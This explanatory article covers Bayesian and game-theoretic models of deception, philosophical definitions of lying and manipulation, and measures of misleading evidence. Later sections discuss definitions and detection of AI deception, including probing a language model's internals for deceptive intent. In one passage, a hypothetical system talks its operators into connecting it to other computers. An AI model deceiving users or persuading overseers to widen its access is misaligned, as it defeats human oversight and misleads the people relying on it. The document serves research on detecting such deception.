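# Bayesian models of belief manipulation: what it means to deceive another agent by shaping its beliefs, and how such models are tested

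## How can one agent's belief be described as something another agent can change?

Bayesian models of belief manipulation describe mathematically how one agent can change another's beliefs. An agent is anything that acts on information about the world, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. The sender is the agent whose words or actions may change a belief, and the receiver is the agent who observes them and revises its beliefs. The models assume that the receiver revises its beliefs by the rules of probability, and that the sender can predict this revision and take it into account when choosing how to act. Biologists, economists and philosophers have long used mathematical models to study signals, and computer scientists now use such models to build and test artificial agents. Much of the interest is in deception, though philosophers disagree about what deception requires, including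 whether a deceiver must intend to deceive.

### Credences and Bayes' rule

Fallis and Lewis point out in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that a big bluff in poker may fail to persuade an opponent that the bettor has a strong hand but still create enough doubt to make him fold. A model in which beliefs are simply present or absent cannot describe this change in the opponent's belief. Bayesian theories therefore use credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain.

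The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two norms for credences that most Bayesians accept. At any one time, the credences in a complete set of rival possibilities must be non-negative and sum to 1. When new evidence arrives, the believer must set the credence in every possibility it rules out to zero, then multiply the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. This keeps the ratios between the remaining credences the same.

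Suppose that a game has two kinds of player, Red and Green, and that players hide their roles. The receiver meets a player and starts with a credence of 1/2 in each role; this starting credence is the prior. The player then takes one of two actions, *a* or *b*. A Red player takes *a* with probability 0.6 and a Green player takes it with probability 0.2; otherwise they take *b*. A rule of this sort, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, is a policy. The receiver knows both policies but does not know which of them this player is following. Before the player moves, the receiver has these credences in the four combinations of role and action:

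| | Player takes *a* | Player takes *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Player is Red | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Player is Green | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If the player takes *a*, the right-hand column drops to zero. This leaves 0.3 for Red and 0.1 for Green, which become 0.75 and 0.25 when scaled up to sum to 1. If the player takes *b*, this leaves 0.2 for Red and 0.4 for Green, so the credence in Red falls to 1/3 after scaling.

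Bayes' rule packs the same calculation into one line. The credence in a hypothesis H after evidence E, known as the posterior, is

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here P(E given H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. For Red and *a*, the calculation is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.75.

The posterior divided by the prior is the number by which an observation multiplies a credence. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022), which introduced the model named Bayesian belief manipulation, calls this number the Bayes factor. For the hypothesis that the player is Red, it is 1.5 after *a* and 2/3 after *b*. Usage varies between fields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the same number the probability ratio, and uses "Bayes' factor"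 for the change in the ratio between the probabilities of two hypotheses. In that sense, *b* has a factor of 0.4/0.8, or 1/2, for Red against Green, whatever the receiver believed beforehand. The posterior divided by the prior does depend on the prior. A receiver who began with a credence of 0.9 in Red would come down only to about 0.82 after *b*, a factor of 0.91. This number is more useful to a sender, who wants to know how one particular receiver's credence will change.

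Suppose the player is Red and knows all of this. Red cannot change the receiver's prior or how the receiver updates it, but the receiver's belief is in effect a function of the action it sees, and Red, as the sender, chooses that action. By taking *b*, Red can lower the receiver's credence that the player is Red from 1/2 to 1/3, and so look more like a Green player.

Even in this simple case, the sender's power is limited. A receiver who is already certain stays certain, because a credence of 1 in Red means a credence of 0 in Green, and multiplying 0 by a Bayes factor still gives 0. An action that both roles take equally often has a Bayes factor of 1, so it doesn't change the receiver's belief. And although a receiver can be wrong about one player, it doesn't follow that a sender could fool the same receiver on average.

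### Signals, best responses and equilibrium

A sender usually cares about changing a receiver's credence because the change affects what the receiver does next. The standard model of this is the sender-receiver game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969 to explain how signals acquire conventional meanings. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) describes its simplest form. The sender learns the state of the world, which the receiver cannot see, and selects a signal. The receiver observes the signal and chooses an act. Both agents' payoffs depend on the state and the act, and in some versions sending a signal also lowers the sender's payoff.

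The interests of the two sides may coincide, conflict completely or fall somewhere between. Lewis studied the case in which they coincide. Huttegger and colleagues illustrate partial conflict with a game between a child and a parent. The child wants food whether or not it is needy, but the parent would rather eat the food herself unless the child needs it. They want the same thing when the child is needy, but a child who is not needy has a motive to look needy.

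The Red and Green example becomes a sender-receiver game once the receiver has something to decide. The state is the player's role, and the signal is the action *a* or *b*. Suppose the receiver must either trust the player or keep away. The receiver gains 2 by trusting a Green player, loses 3 by trusting a Red player, and gets 0 by keeping away. A player of either role gets 1 if the receiver trusts it and 0 otherwise.

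A best response is a choice that gives the highest expected payoff given the chooser's beliefs. The conference slides *Deception and Damage* (2023) express the receiver's best response as the act *y* that maximises the sum of U(θ, *y*) × μ(θ) over all states θ, where U is the receiver's payoff and μ(θ) is its credence in state θ.

With the prior of 1/2, trusting has an expected payoff of ½ × 2 − ½ × 3 = −0.5, so the receiver keeps away. After *b*, the expected payoff is ⅔ × 2 − ⅓ × 3 = ⅓, so the receiver trusts. After *a*, it is −1.75, so the receiver keeps away.

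An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines it for n players as a combination of strategies that "counters" itself, meaning that each player's strategy gives that player the highest possible payoff against the others' strategies.

The policies in the example do not form an equilibrium. Against a receiver who trusts after *b*, a Red player does better by taking *b* every time than by taking it four times in ten. But if all Red players switched and the receiver came to know it, *b* would raise the credence in Red to 5/9, and the receiver would stop trusting players who take *b*. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the receiver's beliefs about the sender's policy are up to date. Fallis and Lewis assume that the receiver always makes the best response to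 the sender's actual strategy, and they note that learning or evolution could produce this fit without the receiver explicitly knowing that strategy. They do not require the two strategies to form an equilibrium, because much of life, including much deception, happens before behaviour has settled down.

### What you think that I think

To choose *b* in order to look Green, Red has to represent the receiver's beliefs as well as the facts. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others theory of mind. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* (Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd, 2026) defines a person's order of theory of mind as the number of times the person can switch mental perspectives. If Amy knows that Ben knows that Amy knows about a surprise party, Amy is using second-order theory of mind.

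A receiver with no theory of mind, a zero-order reasoner, could still play the Red and Green game. It would treat *b* as evidence of Green because Green players produce it twice as often as Red players do. A Red player who thinks "the receiver will lean towards Green if I take *b*" is using first-order theory of mind, having switched perspectives once. A receiver who thinks "this player expects me to read *b* as a sign of Green" has switched twice, to the player's perspective and back to its own, and has reason to suspect that the player is Red and posing as Green.

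Senders sometimes need second-order reasoning too. Aitchison and colleagues give an example from their game, in which Red players hunt for a general whom other players are trying to rescue. If the receiver knows that a Red player can see the general, shooting in the general's direction reveals that the player is Red. If the receiver is unaware of the general, the Red player may be able to shoot without being identified. Red must therefore judge what the receiver thinks Red knows. A player who considered only the facts of the game would make the same choice in both situations.

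Not all papers count orders the same way. *MultiMind* (2025), a study of artificial agents that play the hidden-role game Werewolf, counts guessing other players' identities as first-order and reasoning about what others believe about oneself as second-order. By that count, Red's plain choice of *b* is already second-order.

Beliefs about beliefs could in principle be nested forever, but the benefit of each further level appears to shrink quickly. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013), simulated agents of different orders competed in four games, including rock–paper–scissors. A zero-order agent who remembers that his opponent mostly played paper expects paper again and plays scissors. A first-order agent who has mostly played paper himself expects his opponent to predict paper and play scissors, so he plays rock. A second-order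 agent assumes that his opponent reasons in this first-order way. If she has mostly played paper, he infers that she expects him to play scissors and will play rock, so he plays paper. Across the four games, first-order and second-order agents clearly outperformed opponents of lower order, while a third order added comparatively little. People may stop at about the same depth. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) cites experiments in which people typically reason about others only up to the second order, though Top and colleagues stress that the limit varies with the person and the task.

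### Distance from the truth

When Red takes *b*, the receiver's credences move away from the truth. The usual way to measure this is to assign 1 to a true proposition and 0 to a false one, then calculate how far the credences are from those values. This distance is called the inaccuracy of the credences, and a formula for it is called a scoring rule.

The logarithmic rule measures inaccuracy as the negative natural logarithm of the credence in whatever is true. The player is Red, so the receiver's inaccuracy rises from −ln(1/2) = 0.69 before the action to −ln(1/3) = 1.10 after *b*. The increase, 0.41, is the negative natural logarithm of 2/3, the Bayes factor for the truth, so under this rule the harm to a belief can be calculated directly from that Bayes factor.

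The Brier rule adds up the squared gaps between each credence and its truth value. This penalty is (1 − 1/2)² + (0 − 1/2)² = 0.5 before the action and (1 − 1/3)² + (0 − 2/3)² = 0.89 after *b*. The two rules differ most when an agent is confidently wrong, because the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the credence in the truth approaches 0, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 2.

Philosophers have defended both rules, and Fallis and Lewis take no side between them. With only two possibilities, the choice doesn't affect whether the receiver counts as better or worse informed, because on every measure in the literature the receiver is worse informed when credence shifts from the truth to the falsehood. An observation that has this effect is misleading, whether or not anyone meant it to be.

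### Belief, behaviour and payoff

The same change in a receiver's belief can lead to different changes in what it does and to different gains or losses. In each case below, the player takes *b* and the receiver's credence in Red falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The payoffs are those of the game above, except that in one case the receiver loses 5 instead of 3 when it trusts wrongly.

| Player's true role | Cost of trusting a Red player | Receiver's inaccuracy | Receiver's act | Change in receiver's payoff | Change in player's payoff |
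|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | rises | switches to trust | −3 | +1 |
| Red | 5 | rises | still keeps away | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 3 | falls | switches to trust | +2 | +1 |

With the higher cost, the receiver would trust only if its credence in Red were below 2/7. Its credence is 1/3, so it does not trust, and Red gains nothing from misleading it. The Green player changes the receiver's behaviour in the same way as the successful Red player and earns as much from it, but leaves the receiver better informed and better off.

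*Deception and Damage* treats deception as a property of beliefs and damage as a property of preferences. Given the true state, one belief is more damaging than another if the receiver's best response to it earns the receiver less. By this test, when the other player is Red, the move from 1/2 to 1/3 damages a receiver who stands to lose 3 but not one who stands to lose 5. Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, separates lying from both deception and damage. A lie depends on the accepted meaning of a message, and *b* has none, so a Red player who takes *b* to pass for Green has not lied. Sobel also finds that deception is necessarily damaging only under certain conditions, so neither a false statement nor a loss to the receiver can serve as a general test for deception.

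## What do philosophers require for an act to count as deception?

Philosophers have traditionally defined deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false, according to James Mahon's survey *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). Thomas Carson's definition is slightly looser, because it requires only that the deceiver does not believe the proposition is true.

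### Testing the traditional definition

"Deceive" is a success verb, so an attempt that convinces nobody does not count as deception. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, gives the example of an estate agent who lies about the quality of a parquet floor to a customer who happens to be a skilled carpenter. The customer judges the floor correctly, so the agent has lied to him without deceiving him.

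The resulting belief must also be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner named Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade Gris is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta thinks that Gris is with his cousins, but Gris is in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. Ibbieta lied and meant to deceive his interrogators, but he did not deceive them, because the belief he gave them was true.

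Someone who passes on her own mistake is not a deceiver either. If Steffi wrongly thinks that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, she intentionally causes his false belief, but she believes it too. Carson's definition differs from the traditional one when the speaker has no opinion. If Michael convinces Gertrude that a dangerous bridge is safe, but has no belief about its condition himself, he deceives her by Carson's definition but not by the traditional one.

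Philosophers disagree most about whether deception must be intentional. If Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, Paul might think she means C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, hold that people can deceive by accident in this way. Carson and many others call it merely misleading. Alfred Mele defends the wider usage with the example of mistakenly telling his son that some keys were on his desk. He counts this as unintentional deception because one dictionary sense of "deceive" is to cause a false belief. Krstić (2023), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, replies that causing a false belief is not enough for deception, because miscalculating and misperceiving also cause false beliefs. Krstić agrees that accidents do not count, but does not require intention to exclude them, only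 that the behaviour's function is to mislead.

Finally, many philosophers require the deceiver to work through evidence. If Andrew writes a book that claims to prove that there are vampires in England, and Ben reads it and believes it, then Andrew has deceived him. Andrew would not be deceiving Ben if he caused the same belief by operating on Ben's brain, or by getting him to read somebody else's book on the subject. This condition suits a Bayesian model, since the sender can change the receiver's credences only by giving it something to observe.

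### Lying and misleading with the truth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions in the traditional definition of lying. The liar must make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it. The lie need not succeed, so the estate agent and Ibbieta both count as liars.

A person can deceive without making a statement, addressing the victim or saying anything untrue. Someone can pack a bag to make a thief think that the house will be empty, without saying anything. Two criminals can deceive the FBI by discussing an invented pick-up on a telephone line that they know agents are monitoring, though they never address the agents. Suppose Mary had a date last night with her former boyfriend, Valentino. When her current boyfriend, John, asks whether she has seen Valentino this week, she answers truthfully that Valentino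 has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. If John concludes that she has not seen Valentino, Mary has deceived him without lying. Philosophers call such a remark a palter.

A true statement can mislead a listener who distrusts the speaker. In an old joke, Pavel tells Trofim that he is going to Pinsk. Trofim accuses him of lying, because Pavel really is going to Pinsk and only said so to make Trofim think he was going to Minsk. If Trofim had been less clever and concluded that Pavel was going to Minsk, as Pavel might have intended, Pavel would have deceived him by telling the truth. This double bluff depends on the speaker correctly predicting how the listener will interpret the statement.

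Some philosophers also deny that every liar intends to deceive. A student who tells a dean "I did not plagiarise", when both know that he did, may have no hope of changing the dean's mind. Andreas Stokke counts this as a lie because the student asserts something he believes to be false and proposes that they both accept it for the purposes of the conversation. If Stokke is right, a test for lies will sometimes detect one when the speaker isn't trying to change anyone's beliefs.

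### Eight ways to deceive

Chisholm and Feehan (1977) extended deception well beyond the creation of new false beliefs. A deceiver may add a false belief, sustain one that the victim would otherwise have lost, remove a true belief or block one from forming. In each case the deceiver may either bring about the change or merely allow it. This makes eight ways of deceiving:

| Effect on the victim | By acting | By omission |
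|---|---|---|
| Gains a false belief | Writing a book that claims to prove that vampires exist | Letting someone believe a report that a chief executive resigned because of ill health, when the company forced him out |
| Keeps a false belief | Hiding evidence that would have corrected it | Not correcting a child's belief in Santa Claus |
| Loses a true belief | Distracting a forgetful person so that a memory disappears for good | Failing to prevent such a distraction |
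| Fails to gain a true belief | Hiding the newspaper page that reports a distant earthquake | Not mentioning the earthquake |

The main objection concerns the last two rows, which Chisholm and Feehan call negative deception. A person can be ignorant of Estonia's capital without mistakenly believing it is Riga. Mahon argues that hiding the newspaper page only keeps the reader ignorant. Chisholm and Feehan admit that Augustine and Aquinas did not describe hiding the truth as deception.

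Carson takes the middle position that withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation, promise or professional duty to provide it. Cohen (2023) quotes this view with approval in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*. On this view, an estate agent who does not mention that the last tenant left because of noisy neighbours may be deceiving the customer in a country where agents must disclose such things, but may only be keeping quiet in a country where they need not.

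Ignorance and error are harder to separate in a Bayesian model. Since credences sum to 1, any credence the truth loses must go to falsehoods. If it is spread across many falsehoods, the receiver may end up believing none of them. This does not count as deception under the traditional definition, even though the receiver is now more confident in every falsehood.

### Is a change in credence enough?

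When a Red player takes *b* in the game of hidden roles, the receiver's credence that the player is Green rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Few people would call a credence of 2/3 a belief that the player is Green. If deception requires outright belief, Red has not deceived the receiver, and a poker bluff that only creates doubt is not deception either.

Philosophers have argued about what counts as deception using what Roy Sorensen calls knowledge-lies. A knowledge-liar aims to undermine the hearer's justification for a true belief, so that she no longer knows it, rather than to make her believe the lie. Suppose Ann broke a window. The headteacher is sure that either Ann or Ben did it, and has a credence of 0.9 that it was Ann. Ben confesses to protect Ann. If the headteacher thinks Ben is six times as likely to confess if he is guilty as if he is innocent, her credence in Ann's guilt falls to 0.6.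 She still thinks Ann probably did it, but she may no longer be sure enough to punish her.

Sorensen holds that knowledge-liars do not intend to deceive. His critics answer that they do, because they intend to make the hearer more confident in a falsehood, as Ben does when he raises the headteacher's credence that Ben is guilty from 0.1 to 0.4. In *What liars can tell us about the knowledge norm of practical reasoning*, Fallis analyses Sorensen's examples in a Bayesian framework and argues that they do not support the view that people should act on what they know rather than on what they believe.

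Krstić (2017), in *Knowledge‐lies re‐examined*, defends a version of Sorensen's position in which the liar wants the hearer to stop trusting any testimony on the subject and does not offer the lie as evidence for its own content. This may well be a different intention, but it is less clear that the effect on the hearer differs. If the headteacher's credence of 0.9 came from a witness whom she now ignores, it drops back to what it was before she heard the witness, which also moves her away from the truth.

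Krstić's later analysis counts a less accurate credence as a way of being misled. A Bayesian theory more or less has to do the same, because belief has no natural starting point between a credence of 1/2 and 1, and a receiver may change its behaviour at any point in that range.

### Deception and manipulation

The traditional definition may also be too broad. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, describes a drug company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers wrongly come to believe that the blue pills are more potent than a rival's otherwise identical orange ones. The company intentionally causes this false belief, but Cohen denies that it deceives anyone, because pills must have some colour and no colour is true or false.

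Cohen's explanation is that a manipulator makes the victim's judgement work badly, while a deceiver leaves it working normally but gives it false information. In another of his cases, one shop announces a 3% surcharge for paying by credit card, while the shop next door presents the same terms as a discount for paying in cash. Most people conclude that the second shop is cheaper. Since both notices are accurate, Cohen attributes the mistake to the customers' faulty reasoning, which the second shopkeeper foresaw and exploited.

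On this account, a deceiver must convey a falsehood that directly causes the victim's false belief. Cohen allows people to convey falsehoods by gesture or implication, so the packed bag and Mary's answer about Valentino still count as deception. The direct-cause requirement excludes a case in which A tells B something so implausible that B does not believe it at first. B then reasons that A would hardly dare to say it if it were untrue, and so comes to believe it, as A planned. Cohen calls this manipulation, because B was persuaded by misjudging A's boldness rather than by the assertion itself.

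This last distinction is hard to draw in a Bayesian model. To update on any assertion, a receiver must estimate how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were true and how likely if it were false. When B reflects on A's boldness, B is estimating the second probability, which is the same indirect reasoning that all testimony requires in such a model.

The boundary matters morally to Cohen because he thinks deception is wrong unless something justifies it, whereas much manipulation, such as smiling to ease a conversation or choosing a good moment to ask a favour, needs no justification. Fallis (2024), in *Deceiving versus manipulating*, argues that cases like the blue pills are even more common than Cohen suggests, especially online. He proposes separating deception from manipulation by whether the person uses misleading evidence, and he denies that the distinction supports Cohen's moral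 claim.

In 2018 Cohen was inclined to treat all deception as a kind of manipulation, but by 2023 he was arguing that the two only partly overlap. Much of his case rests on manipulation that hides nothing. For example, a mother reproaches her daughter with the hardship of bringing her up, and the daughter gives way out of guilt even though she sees exactly what her mother is doing. Doctors have also found that placebos can work when they tell patients that the pills are placebos. Radim Bělohrad had argued that all manipulation is deceptive because manipulators cannot be open about their intentions, and that apparent exceptions are coercion. Cohen finds this implausible because a person who gives in to an obvious attempt at seduction cannot excuse adultery by claiming duress.

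By Cohen's standard, the sender in most Bayesian models deceives the receiver but does not manipulate it, despite the name "Bayesian belief manipulation". A receiver that always follows Bayes' rule makes no reasoning errors for the sender to exploit, so the sender can influence it only through the evidence.

### Deception in a causal game

Logicians have translated some of these conditions into symbols. Heidenreich reviewed several attempts and preferred a definition by Chiaki Sakama and colleagues, in which agent *i* lies to agent *j* about *p* if

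C_ij *p* ∧ B_i ¬*p* ∧ I_i B_j *p*.

That is, *i* communicates *p* to *j*, *i* believes that *p* is false, and *i* intends *j* to believe *p*. The formula specifies exactly how these conditions combine, but it gives no way to find out whether a computer program believes or intends anything.

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) defines belief and intention through behaviour. A structural causal game is a diagram of what each agent can observe and choose, and of how those choices affect everyone's payoffs. Researchers can use it to work out what an agent would have done in a slightly different game. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition to be false. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome explains its choice of policy, so that it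 would have been willing to choose another policy if the outcome were certain anyway.

Call the sender S and the receiver T, for "target". S deceives T about a proposition if three conditions hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. S does not believe the proposition.

Ward and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. S knows which it is, but T does not. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this and decides whether to attack. T gets 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong S alone, and 0 otherwise. S gets 2 if T does not attack, plus 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak:

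| S's type | S's action | S's payoff if T attacks | S's payoff if T does not attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Defends | 1 | 3 |
| Strong | Retreats | 0 | 2 |
| Weak | Defends | 0 | 2 |
| Weak | Retreats | 1 | 3 |

In one equilibrium of this game, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S gets 2 by defending but would get 1 by retreating, because T would attack. When S defends, T expects 0.9 from holding back and 0.1 from attacking, so it has no reason to switch.

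Now suppose that S is weak. T does not attack. It would do the same if it knew that S was strong, but it would attack if it knew that S was weak, so T falsely believes that S is strong. If T had decided never to attack, a weak S would retreat and get 3 instead of 2, so S defends with the intention of preventing an attack. The third condition holds because S defends whether it is strong or weak, and therefore does not count as believing that it is strong. All three conditions hold, so S has deceived T.

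Two further examples show what the second half of the philosophical definition excludes. In the first, one submarine honestly reports the position of a minefield to another, but noise garbles the message and the second submarine gets the position wrong. Ward and colleagues do not count this as deception because the sender did not intend to cause the false belief. In the second, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate calls a ball in when it was out. The umpire intends the player to believe the call but also believes it, so the case does not meet the third condition.

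A program can check these conditions because they concern what agents would do in fully described games. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) presents a program that compares a policy with an honest alternative in every possible starting situation of a small game.

The war game also differs from the Bayesian approach in that the deception does not change T's credences. Both types of S defend, so defending has a Bayes factor of 1, and T's credence that S is strong stays at 0.9 after it sees S defend. By defending, a weak S withholds the evidence of its weakness that an honest policy of retreating would have provided. In Chisholm and Feehan's terms, S sustains a false belief that T already had. A model that compared T's credences only before and after the action would not detect this.

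Inferring belief from behaviour has drawbacks. In the hidden-role game, a receiver who stands to lose 3 by trusting a Red player trusts after seeing *b*, and so counts as believing that the player is Green. A receiver who stands to lose 5 keeps away and does not count as believing it, although both have a credence of 2/3. More oddly, because the sender S defends in every case, it counts as having no belief about its own type, even though it knows what its type is. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions, and that a continuous measure of belief might be more precise.

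The first condition may also be too weak, because it mentions T's decision and not T's belief. Cohen imagines that Paul plays on Mary's emotions to make her like him, and in doing so unintentionally gives her some false beliefs. If those beliefs affect her decision and Paul does not share them, he appears to meet all three conditions. Yet he would not count as deceiving her under Cohen's view or the traditional definition.

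An earlier paper by the same group, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), gives a broader definition. It defines an incentive to deceive without referring to belief or intention. Roughly, S has an incentive to deceive T about a fact if S gains from influencing T's decision, would have no such incentive if T could observe the fact, and T would act differently if it could. This covers omissions, and even cases where S denies T access to information that S itself lacks. A philosopher might object that S only keeps T ignorant, without deceiving it. The paper defends the broad definition as a demanding standard of truthfulness, which may be what the designer of a safety-critical system wants.

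### Strategic deception and what goes on inside

In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (2026, work in progress), Thormann argues that a definition of deception needs to refer to the deceiver's internal states. He argues against two recent definitions that avoid this. Tarsney calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move the listener's beliefs away from those she would hold with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Dung's minimal condition for a system to be able to deceive is that its behaviour causes false beliefs and occurs because those beliefs serve its goals.

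Thormann objects that both definitions count honest mistakes as deception. In one example, Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so she thinks it is Tuesday when it is Monday. John mocks her for saying so, and she shows him the phone to stop him. She gives John a false belief because it serves her goal of not looking foolish, but she is only mistaken. Thormann also imagines a language model that has picked up from internet forums the false claim that a seahorse emoji exists, and convinces a user by citing one of those forums.

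His alternative replaces belief and desire with simpler states called g-beliefs and g-desires. A g-belief that *p* and a g-desire for *q* together cause behaviour that tends to bring about *q* if *p* is true. The two must also be able to vary separately, and different combinations must cause different behaviour. A thermostat just about qualifies, since it has one state for the measured temperature and another for the target, but a table does not, because it cannot vary its behaviour.

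On this definition, a system strategically deceives another agent if it g-believes the truth but either causes the other agent to g-believe something false or prevents that agent from g-believing the truth. The system's behaviour must also come from a g-desire for the other agent to be wrong in this way and a g-belief that the behaviour will bring this about. A strategic deceiver therefore needs at least first-order theory of mind, meaning states that represent what another agent believes. The thermostat has no such states, so it cannot deceive.

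Thormann's objection about honest mistakes does not apply to the causal-game definition, which he does not discuss. Mary acts as though it were Tuesday and would not have shown John the phone had she known it was Monday, so she believes what she tells him and fails that definition's third condition. But the two definitions differ on a weak S who learned to defend by trial and error. If S represents nothing about T's beliefs, it deceives T under the causal-game definition but does not deceive strategically.

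One possible reply to Thormann comes from Tarsney, who points out that a system able to talk its operators into connecting it to other computers is a threat "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Thormann agrees, but thinks that a system that represents its listeners' beliefs can adapt to each of them and is therefore more likely to succeed. He adds that a skilled deceiver may behave exactly like an honest agent, in which case only examining its internal states could tell them apart. He also concedes that his definition does not suit humans, whose real beliefs and intentions matter more than the simplified versions.

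It is still unclear whether any language model meets the definition. Thormann cites experiments in which simple classifiers called probes, trained on a model's internal activity, could identify which statements the model treated as true and what a character in a story believed. Nobody has yet shown that models use these representations of truth and belief to choose deceptive answers. Thormann suggests probing a model as it finishes a deceptive answer to see whether it represents the listener as acquiring a false belief. Researchers could then interfere with that representation and check whether the model becomes worse at deceiving.

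## When has a belief been made worse?

When there are only two possibilities, a belief gets worse whenever credence moves from the truth to the falsehood. With three or more, credence can also move from one falsehood to another, so a signal can move the receiver closer to the truth in one respect and further from it in another. A formal definition of misleading therefore needs a measure of a belief's distance from the truth and a baseline to compare the belief with, such as what the receiver believed before the signal or what it would have believed after a different one.

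### Ruling out a falsehood

The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave an influential definition of misinformation in his book *Signals* (2010). A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of a false one. Skyrms writes of probabilities rather than credences so that his theory covers signals between bacteria, which presumably have no beliefs, but the definition works the same way for credences.

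Fallis and Lewis argue that the second half of this definition is too broad. Suppose a street performer has hidden a ball under the first of three cups. A spectator who has no idea where it is turns over the third cup and finds it empty. Her credences in the three cups move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). Her credence in the empty second cup has gone up, so by Skyrms's definition she has received misinformation. But she now knows one place where the ball isn't, and she has no new reason to prefer the second cup to the first, since both credences have grown by half. Any evidence that rules out one false possibility but not another has this effect, because the remaining credences must grow until they sum to 1.

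The definition also gives odd results when evidence arrives in stages, because it can count every stage as misinformation even though the receiver ends up better informed. Suppose again that the first state is the true one, and that a first piece of evidence moves the receiver from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). This counts as misinformation because the probability of the second state has risen. A second piece of evidence then moves the receiver to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which also counts because the probability of the third state has risen. Over the two steps together, however, the probability of the true state rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and that of each false state falls from 1/3 to 1/4.

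Two misleading pieces of evidence can sometimes help when taken together. Fallis and Lewis accept this but point out that the second piece usually would not mislead someone who already had the first. Here the second step counts as misinformation even for a receiver who has already taken the first step. Evidence that reversed the first step, from (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) back to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), would also count as misinformation.

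### Accuracy as the test

Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads if and only if it makes the receiver's credences less accurate. The logarithmic rule and the Brier rule both give sensible results for the cups and for the two-step case. In each row of this table the first state is the true one, and a higher number means a less accurate belief:

| Credences | Logarithmic inaccuracy | Brier inaccuracy |
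|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Finding the third cup empty lowers the spectator's inaccuracy under both rules. Each step of the two-step case lowers it too, so two errors no longer add up to an improvement.

A harder case is a signal that rules out one falsehood but also lowers the credence in the truth. Fallis and Lewis imagine a species whose females are terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, in equal numbers. Terrestrial females give one call 7/9 of the time and a second call 2/9 of the time. Amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females always give a third call. If an amphibious female gives the first call, a male who knows these frequencies changes his credences in terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (7/9, 2/9, 0). He has correctly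 ruled out an aquatic female, but he now thinks she is probably terrestrial.

The male's inaccuracy rises from 1.10 to 1.50 under the logarithmic rule and from 0.67 to 1.21 under the Brier rule, so the call misleads him. Fallis and Lewis reach the same verdict without choosing a rule, by comparing both his beliefs with (2/3, 1/3, 0). That belief is more accurate than his final belief, (7/9, 2/9, 0), because it gives more credence to the truth and no more to either falsehood. It is no more accurate than his initial belief, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), because it gives the truth the same credence and puts all the rest on one falsehood. His final belief must therefore be less accurate than his initial one.

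### Where the scoring rules disagree

The logarithmic rule depends only on the credence in the truth. The Brier rule also depends on how the remaining credence is spread, and it gives a worse score when most of that credence is in a single falsehood. A signal can therefore count as misleading under one rule but not the other.

In a later paper, *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, Lewis and Fallis imagine a detective who suspects Tom, Dick and Harry of a murder that Tom committed. Her credences in their guilt are 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, respectively. She then finds evidence that clears Harry and has no bearing on the other two, so her credences become 1/4, 3/4 and 0. Her logarithmic inaccuracy falls from 1.95 to 1.39, but her Brier inaccuracy rises slightly, from 1.10 to 1.13. Under the Brier rule, someone who truthfully told her that Harry was innocent would have misled her.

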